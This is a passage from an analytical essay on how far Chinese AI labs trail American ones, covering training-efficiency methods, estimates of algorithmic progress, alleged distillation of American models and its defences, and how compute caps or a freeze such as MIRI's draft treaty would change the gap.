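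The design also has drawbacks. All 671 billion parameters must stay in memory, even though the model uses few of them at once. The router can also send most tokens to a few experts, so that the others learn little and their chips sit idle. V3 corrects this during training by slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones.

Attention takes more computation and memory as texts grow longer. For each token, the model stores a set of numbers called keys and values, and it processes each new token using those of all the tokens before it. Ordinary attention with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses these to 576, about 57 times fewer, and reconstructs what it needs. DeepSeek's V3.2 models, from late 2025, added sparse attention. A small network that needs little computation scores all the earlier tokens, and the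 main attention block uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or 1.6% of the tokens in a 128,000-token text.

V4 combines the two ideas. *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's 2026 technical report, says that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro performs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 needs and stores 10% as much. Most of this benefit comes at inference. But reinforcement learning consists largely of generating long answers, so more efficient attention also reduces the computation needed for that kind of training.

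Low-precision training makes each operation faster instead of reducing the number of operations. Labs used to train mostly with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, an H800, the cut-down H100 that Nvidia sold in China until late 2023, works about twice as fast and needs half the memory for the same values. But eight bits can represent few distinct values. If one number in a large table is unusually big, scaling the table to fit it rounds many of the small ones to zero. DeepSeek's V3 gives each small block of numbers its own scale, adds up the results at higher precision, and keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In DeepSeek's tests, the training loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

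An optimiser is the algorithm that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. For years most labs used Adam or its variant AdamW, which both adjust the step size for each parameter separately. The American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon in 2024. It treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reported that Muon needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW to reach the same loss. Moonshot then used a stabilised version for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

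DeepSeek also made reinforcement learning cheaper. The standard method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score. The model then learns from the difference between the prediction and the actual score. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, drops the second network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

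advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose one of four answers is correct and scores 1, and the others score 0. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones get about −0.6 each, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

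*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the results of applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, with answers scored mainly by automatic checks. The first-attempt score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning and related data at $294,000 in chip rental, excluding the cost of training V3.

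### Published sizes, and the famous cost figure

The table lists the models with enough figures to estimate pre-training compute. Qwen3-Max's active parameters are calculated from its reported FLOP, and the compute for the other three is calculated using the rule of six.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
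| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1 trillion | about 70 billion | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | about 9.4 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro has more than twice as many total parameters as V3, but only a third more active parameters. The most recent flagships, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max, are larger still, though total size alone doesn't determine training compute. As an illustration, if K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion parameters, had V4-Pro's active share and token count, its pre-training would have taken about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot may have chosen a quite different active share or token count. According to The Business Times, the company told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's performance came from original changes to the architecture.

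The best-known number about Chinese efficiency is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips and calculated the cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the reinforcement learning that later produced R1.

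AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put DeepSeek's real cost nearer $1.6 billion, and says that the company bought a large number of chips just before the sanctions took effect. A lab that already knew exactly what to do could have repeated the final run for roughly the smaller amount. Working out what to do took many more chips, which remained available for later models.

### Efficiency also helps the leader

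If Chinese labs get more from each chip, one might expect them to overtake the labs that waste chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this need not happen. They describe a chain from money to performance:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations, according to the price of hardware, and fₐ converts operations into performance, according to the quality of the algorithms. Improving either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also benefits the developer with the largest budget.

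Suppose capability rises by ten points whenever effective compute (operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows tenfold. A leader with ten times a follower's compute is then ten points ahead. If efficiency improves tenfold for both, each gains ten points, so the follower reaches the leader's old level but is still ten points behind. As long as both keep improving this way, the follower will keep reaching the leader's earlier levels without narrowing the gap.

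Pilz and colleagues add that leaders can widen the gap by raising their spending faster and keeping their discoveries secret. Chinese labs mostly publish theirs. An American lab with 30 times the chips can read how V3's attention works and use it too. Publishing a method therefore helps a follower catch up only if the follower needs it more than its rivals do, or if they are slow to adopt it.

In the model, followers do catch up if performance has a ceiling, because the leader then gains little from better efficiency while the access effect continues to bring others closer. Pilz and colleagues have in mind tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where accuracy can hardly rise further. A freeze would impose a ceiling by agreement, though how much of the access effect continued would depend on its terms.

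### How fast does the required computation fall?

Published estimates of the annual fall run from about three times to 60 times. Most of the spread comes from measuring different things.

The older figure of about three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

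L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then let each parameter and each training token count for more in later years, and used hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly this "effective" size grew. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. This estimate covers only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects two similar estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency: Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and a figure of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

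Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability scores instead of loss, on the scale that Epoch later turned into its index. They assumed

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the models that advanced the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

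e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

The plausible range is one to 50. Much of that uncertainty comes from k, which rests on three families of four models each. Using only Llama 2 gives a rate of four, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. Following the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raised the central estimate to nine. The estimates exclude distilled models because the computation spent on the teacher doesn't appear in the student's total.

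The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It fitted lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given capability with the least computation at the time. The required computation fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. These figures include post-training and measure catch-up, which is how quickly the computation needed to match a capability falls after a developer first reaches it.

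Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because the first developer to reach a level usually uses as much compute as it takes, while those who follow can concentrate on using less. But some of the measured fall in compute may not come from greater efficiency. Readers of the MIRI post objected that developers tune later models more heavily to benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that reasoning models do well partly by using more computation on each answer. The author agreed that the first two were important limitations, but answered that reasoning training is a form of algorithmic progress.

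The measured catch-up rate also depends heavily on the starting model. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and matched o3 in Ho and colleagues' results. Nine months later, V4-Pro scored slightly above o3 on Epoch's index with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated compute. That would be a reduction of well over 60 times a year. But Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its level, which inflates the rate, and the figure for V4-Pro leaves out post-training, which inflates it further.

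All these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions can change some of them nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data. The catch-up rate is the closest match to what a Chinese lab is doing, but like the lag, it comes from years when leaders kept releasing stronger models that other labs could learn from.

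### Do the gains reach labs with less computation?

A single annual rate implies that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this at small scale and found that it doesn't hold for the most important methods. They describe the advantage of a new algorithm over an old one as a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm uses C operations, the new one gets the same performance from C/f(C).

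They first took a small modern transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its improvements with older versions, one at a time. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the architecture that transformers replaced, but the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9-fold. Even with generous estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, data and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens), the total gain at small scale was 76-fold. The 2024 study had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period.

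Then they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss that small models can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. But a modern transformer and one with 2017 components improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so the later refinements helped about equally at every size.

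Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a change in how developers divide computation between model size and data, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues say the exact multipliers could be sensitive to the measured slope for LSTMs. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning.

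They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from algorithmic progress than those with small budgets. But Chinese labs are small only by American standards. The runs in the table above used roughly 230 to 1,150 times as much computation as the 2023 level in the extrapolation, more than enough to benefit from transformers and Chinchilla scaling.

Measured against an ordinary transformer, a modern mixture-of-experts model has a twofold advantage for both the lab behind Grok 4 and the lab behind Qwen3-Max, although Grok 4 used 33 times the compute. The leader's algorithmic gain looks larger only when measured against LSTMs, and labs today are not choosing between LSTMs and transformers. By the study's rates, the advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year while compute grows 4.1 times a year, so it rises with about the 0.35 power of compute. On this rough estimate, a lab with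 33 times the compute would show a gain about 3.4 times as large.

Limited compute is a bigger handicap in finding the next method of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose benefit grows with scale may look mediocre or even harmful in small tests. A lab needs a lot of compute to tell whether such an algorithm works, so a lab with few chips can test only a few. Methods that help equally at every scale are easier for it to find or adopt. Muon is an example, since its inventors developed it on small models and Moonshot then showed that it worked on larger ones. When a method's benefit grows with scale, a lab with few chips uses the least compute by waiting until a lab with more chips has shown that the method works.

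## How much do they owe to distilling American models?

Distillation has almost certainly helped Chinese labs, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. The US government considers it the main reason that Chinese models have come so close to American ones, while people who know the Chinese developers' work call it one factor among several. Distillation suits a lab with few chips because the leading lab has already done the computation needed to find good answers, and the follower only has to query the leader's model for them.

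### Learning from a model's text

Users of a closed model normally see only the text it returns, so a developer that wants to learn from it has to work from its replies. The developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large set of prompts, discards the poor replies, and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples.

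Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an investigation carried in The Straits Times. One of the documents shows that a distillation project can be small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Developers can reuse such examples in training without querying the original model again.

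A student model learns more from replies that include the reasoning, just as a worked solution to a mathematics problem teaches more than the answer alone. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A reconstruction can be a good worked solution even if it differs from the steps Claude actually took.

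In reinforcement learning, the teacher model can also score the student's attempts against a list of criteria. This helps with tasks that have no automatic check, such as writing a legal memo. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way, and that labs also use Claude to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks for their own models.

Copying is more efficient when the student can see the teacher's probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it knows and then picks one. Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for token v, and q(v) the student's. If the student sees only the text, it knows which token x the teacher picked, and training reduces

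loss from text = −log q(x)

If it sees all the probabilities, training reduces

loss from probabilities = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "therefore" 30% and "hence" 10%. A reply contains just one of these words, so the student would need many replies to learn the proportions, while the full list gives them at once. Averaged over many replies, the first loss equals the second. Text therefore pushes the student in the same direction, but with more noise, and the student needs more data.

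A lab that distils its own model has these probabilities, the unedited reasoning, and as many replies as its chips can produce. Anthropic calls distilling one's own model legitimate and routine. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also see its probabilities.

Distilling a competitor's model isn't illegal in itself, according to Reuters, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

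### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the release of R1 (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). It repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China. The memo described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" of OpenAI and other American labs (Defense One, 2026). According to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee, OpenAI also accused Chinese companies in the memo of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation.

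On 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes a larger accusation that Anthropic made in June in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which accompanies its October 2026 report. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts.

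The table sets Anthropic's counts beside the uses that US agencies described in September.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer sought, according to Anthropic | What the agencies say it used American models for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | training data for the R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic work, coding, computer use, vision | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
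| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use | reasoning and coding in its M2 model |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | coding, customer service and other skills in Qwen |

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, addressed the issue in a White House memo on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios also said that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), and ASIS International reports that he described them as comparable "on select benchmarks". The memo named no companies, but TechRadar reported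 that a State Department cable soon afterwards mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Kimi K3's release on 16 July prompted threats from the US government. President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*, a Deutsche Welle article republished by ABP Live. On 23 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. US Commerce Department officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month.

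The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning.

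The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That objection is fair, but the dates in this part of the advisory are confusing. It lists Grok 4 and GPT-5, released in July and August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. The list makes sense only if it also covers later revisions of V3 and R1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so not every entry implies that a company evaded a restriction.

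In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed 151 million training queries to Alibaba, about five times the June figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot that month of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude, according to The Korea Times. This would be distillation only if they also trained on Claude's replies.

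In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on capabilities taken from American models. It added that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

### Denials and interests

Beijing rejects the accusations. It says that many AI companies use distillation, and it accuses the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to The Korea Times. In Chengdu, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six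 companies answered requests for comment. Reuters says that Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

The American companies have a commercial interest in this question. In August, Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $10 for Claude Sonnet 5. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reports that OpenAI decided to cut the price of one model by 80% and Anthropic dropped a planned increase. Sanctions on Chinese developers would ease the pressure on American prices. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public, and investors would pay more for their shares if rivals couldn't copy their lead.

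Anthropic also has a policy aim. It argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that export controls don't work, when the progress depends "in significant part" on distillation. *2028* (2026), its policy paper from May, calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and says that together they might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If that is right, chips and distillation together are worth between several months and a year and a half to Chinese labs. The estimate doesn't separate the two, and it comes from a company that wants both measures.

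Outsiders can't check the counts, which rest on account data that only Anthropic and its partners hold. SCSP presents them as the company's allegations and says nobody has verified them independently. But Chinese researchers describe the practice openly in their papers. In April 2025, for example, an Alibaba team reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Chinese developers do train on American models' output, but how much they use and how it affects their flagship models are much less certain.

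### What a student gains

The clearest experiment comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own model. Its R1 paper describes fine-tuning smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 mathematics competition that DeepSeek had used to track R1-Zero, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation, it scored only 47%.

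Copying therefore worked much better than independent practice, but the student still scored lower than its teacher. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, where the student scored 62.1% and the teacher 71.5%. Size matters too, since a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9% on the mathematics. DeepSeek also had advantages that a lab distilling Claude lacks, including R1's full reasoning and unlimited access to the model. But a flagship student with trillions of parameters can absorb more of what it copies, so the experiment may understate how close such a model could get to its teacher.

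Distilled text is far too scarce to replace pre-training. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be

3.4 × 10⁶ × 5,000 = 1.7 × 10¹⁰ tokens

That is about 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. Agentic sessions can be longer, and Moonshot queried other American models, but ten times as much text would still be only 1%. Moonshot had to build its base model from other data and with its own chips. Distilled text can matter more in post-training, which uses much less text. In the R1 experiment, 800,000 examples were enough to greatly improve a model.

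The dates for K3 support this division. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot released K3. Pre-training a flagship model usually takes months, so if Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's replies, it almost certainly did so in post-training. The replies could have substantially improved K3's coding and tool use, but they can't account for its architecture or most of its training.

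### How much of the catch-up does it explain?

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to which Chinese lab does best. By February, Anthropic had attributed about 87 times as many to MiniMax as to DeepSeek. Yet MiniMax made none of the five models that set new Chinese records on Epoch's index between December and July. Those came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba, which has the highest count in the table, and DeepSeek, which has the lowest, each set one of the records. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different periods and include only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected. But if the labs' performance depended mainly on distillation, MiniMax ought to have been well ahead of DeepSeek.

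The history of the capability gap also doesn't closely match the timing of the known distillation campaigns. SCSP, reading values off Epoch's chart, estimates that American models led Chinese ones by about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. Most of the narrowing happened before or just as the campaigns the agencies describe began, and the gap then grew while those campaigns continued. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, though, and American progress sped up once reasoning models arrived. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmark data can't separate them from the effects of distillation.

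K3's uneven results look more like those of a distilled model. It came close to Fable 5 in coding and agentic work, which Anthropic says Moonshot targeted, and was far behind in cybersecurity, where American labs restrict what their public models will do. A lab can't distill answers that a model refuses to give. But Moonshot may simply have put more effort into the skills that customers pay for.

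Z.ai's progress in cybersecurity is harder to explain by copying. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding from September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Z.ai could have learned general coding skills from related public models, and Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Collecting worked exploits would have been much harder, so some of the ability probably came from Z.ai's own training.

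Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, played down the role of distillation in K3, telling Deutsche Welle that much of the model's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. She also compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests without understanding the subject. The two people familiar with Chinese developers made a similar case to Reuters, listing engineering, algorithms, data and model design alongside distillation. Even Anthropic, in its May paper, lists talent as a reason Chinese labs have stayed close.

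This evidence suggests that distillation made a real contribution to post-training, especially in coding, reasoning and tool use, but that the Chinese labs trained the base models themselves. It doesn't support the agencies' description of distillation as the core of the labs' development, though it doesn't rule out a gain of several months on particular skills. The disclosures don't settle the matter because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out, they don't quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

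Prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao (2026), *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. House investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, about their use of such models. These companies mostly gain a cheap model they can adapt. The American frontier labs gain less, because training on a weaker model's outputs does less to improve a stronger model, though they can still learn from the methods that Chinese labs publish.

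### The defences of autumn 2026

American labs can keep selling answers while withholding the reasoning that makes those answers most useful for training. On 12 October, Anthropic said that new restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning had cut the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and put the rate of false alarms below 0.1%.

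These figures are Anthropic's own, and they cover only the extraction it detects. They also concern reasoning, so a lab that can still get finished answers keeps part of the benefit of distilling. But Z.ai missed its November release of GLM-5.5, and Reuters' sources blamed this partly on stronger American safeguards, which is some outside evidence that the safeguards have an effect. If losing access can delay a flagship model, Z.ai was relying on American output to a meaningful degree.

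The September advisory recommends going further by subtly changing the replies that suspected distillers receive. Providers can vary the style, limit the depth of reasoning, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the user. The Next Web points out that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

### What a stopped teacher can still teach

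A freeze on new models wouldn't by itself end distillation. American companies would presumably keep selling access to their existing models, and each reply could still be used as a training example. Followers would also no longer have to switch to new models as they came out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the best model stayed the same for a year, the data a follower had already collected from it wouldn't go out of date, and the follower could query it methodically, find where its own model was weak and ask for more examples in those areas.

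This would last only as long as the labs had access to the model. Defences like Anthropic's could make a frozen model nearly as hard to learn from as a secret one, and labs could get no replies at all from a model that its developer had never released. They would also still need chips to train their own models.

Imitating a teacher that has stopped improving can also, at best, bring the student level with it. Averaged over many replies, both losses described above are lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. DeepSeek's experiments suggest that real students tend to fall somewhat short of the teacher.

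A follower can do better than its teacher if it has another source of information, such as a program that checks answers. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If the follower asks eight times and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is

1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 98%

A student that trains only on the teacher's correct solutions may come to solve such problems more reliably than the teacher. That gain comes from checking the solutions, and the method doesn't help with problems the teacher never solves. For those, the follower needs its own research and reinforcement learning. During a freeze, it would also get no new breakthroughs from the frontier labs. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned in 2024 that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs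 by others.

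## Which kinds of freeze would let them catch up?

Some freezes would let Chinese labs overtake American ones, while others would preserve the present gap. The outcome depends on which countries stop and whether they limit computation, research or both. The table compares five arrangements for an American leader and a Chinese follower, assuming both comply.

| Arrangement | What the leader may still do | What the follower may still do | Effect on the capability gap |
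|---|---|---|---|
| The United States halts alone | run its existing models | everything | closes, then reverses |
| Both countries halt | run its existing models | run its existing models | stays as it is |
| Cap on training compute, research free | train up to the cap and improve its methods in private | the same, with fewer chips | shrinks, but a lead in methods remains and could grow |
| Cap on training compute, research shared | train up to the cap and publish its methods | the same, using the leader's methods too | shrinks towards zero |
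| Cap on training compute, capability research banned | train up to the cap with the methods it has | the same | stays for existing models, small for new ones |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI estimate in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months after an American halt. That is roughly the measured lag, so the estimate is right only if Chinese labs could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. Once they drew level, the halt wouldn't stop them from going further, and the frontier would start moving again with a Chinese lab in front.

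If both countries halted, the gap on the starting day would last as long as the halt did. The rules would have to address existing models and distillation. If companies could still release models they had already trained, the public gap might widen, because American labs probably have stronger unreleased models. If the halt didn't cover distillation, Chinese labs could still use it to narrow the gap.

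### What a cap removes

A cap takes away the advantage of a larger training run but not that of better methods. Imagine that the leader trains with ten times the follower's compute and is six months ahead in algorithms. An agreement then caps every run at the follower's level. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, six months of progress is worth

√3 ≈ 1.7

and if it rises sixfold a year, √6 ≈ 2.4. Before the cap, the leader's effective compute was therefore 17 to 24 times the follower's. For new models under the cap, it is only 1.7 to 2.4 times as large. On a scale where ten times the effective compute adds ten points, the gap falls from about 12 points to 2.4 at the lower rate, and from about 14 to 3.9 at the higher one.

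The leader would still have its old model, which it trained with ten times the compute that the cap allows. To match that model with a new one, it would need to make its methods ten times as efficient, which would take about 2.1 years at the lower rate and 1.3 years at the higher. Until then, the leader's best model would stay the same while the follower's improved. If the follower kept pace in research, it would match the old model six months after the leader did.

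The height of the cap matters as well. If the agreement set it at the leader's level instead, the follower could increase its training compute tenfold, but only if it could get the chips. With a cap at Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a Chinese lab would need the whole of Huawei's Horinger site for six months to match that run, on the earlier assumptions. Export controls would therefore continue to hold Chinese labs back under a high cap, but would matter much less for training under a low one.

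### What the leader's extra chips can still do

The leader would keep its chips, most of which it wasn't using for final training runs. Those runs account for a minority of companies' spending on R&D compute, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A lab with ten times the chips could therefore run ten times as many experiments below the cap.

Those experiments could preserve or widen its lead in methods. If the leader's efficiency rose threefold a year and the follower's twofold, the leader's initial 1.7-fold advantage would grow to 2.6-fold after one year and 3.9-fold after two. If the follower's efficiency rose fourfold a year because it was copying methods as well as inventing them, the advantage would shrink to 1.3-fold after one year.

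Labs could also use spare chips for reinforcement learning if the cap doesn't count it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether to count only pre-training or also post-training and inference. If the cap covered only pre-training, two labs could start from equally large base models, and the one with more chips could then give its model ten times as much reinforcement learning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on pre-training but warns that future agreements may have to focus on post-training or inference.

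A limit on training also leaves a lab free to use more computation on each answer. When a program can check the solutions, a lab that can run ten attempts at each problem gets far better results from the same model than a lab that can run only one. Even if a Chinese lab's model were as capable as the leader's, the leader could therefore do more with its own by using more computation.

These calculations assume that a method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past methods helped more in larger runs. The leader's newest methods might therefore save less under the cap than they did in its old, larger runs. If six months of its research saved a factor of 2.4 at the old scale but only 1.5 at a tenth of that scale, its advantage under the cap would be a factor of 1.5.

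Progress would probably also slow for both sides, since part of the measured improvement came from making runs larger. The follower could no longer wait for the leader to prove a method in a huge run. Labs would look for methods that work at the permitted size. They could test these often, and the lab with more chips could test more of them. So scale dependence reduces the leader's advantage when a cap begins, but doesn't stop the leader from building a new one.

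### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the November 2025 draft as one example of an agreement to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce three limits on computation:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- No one may use more than 10²³ FLOP in a further training run on a model that predates the agreement.
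- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It restricts work on better AI chips, ways to manufacture them, and training methods that spread a run across many sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. A low cap combined with a ban on capability research comes close to a halt.

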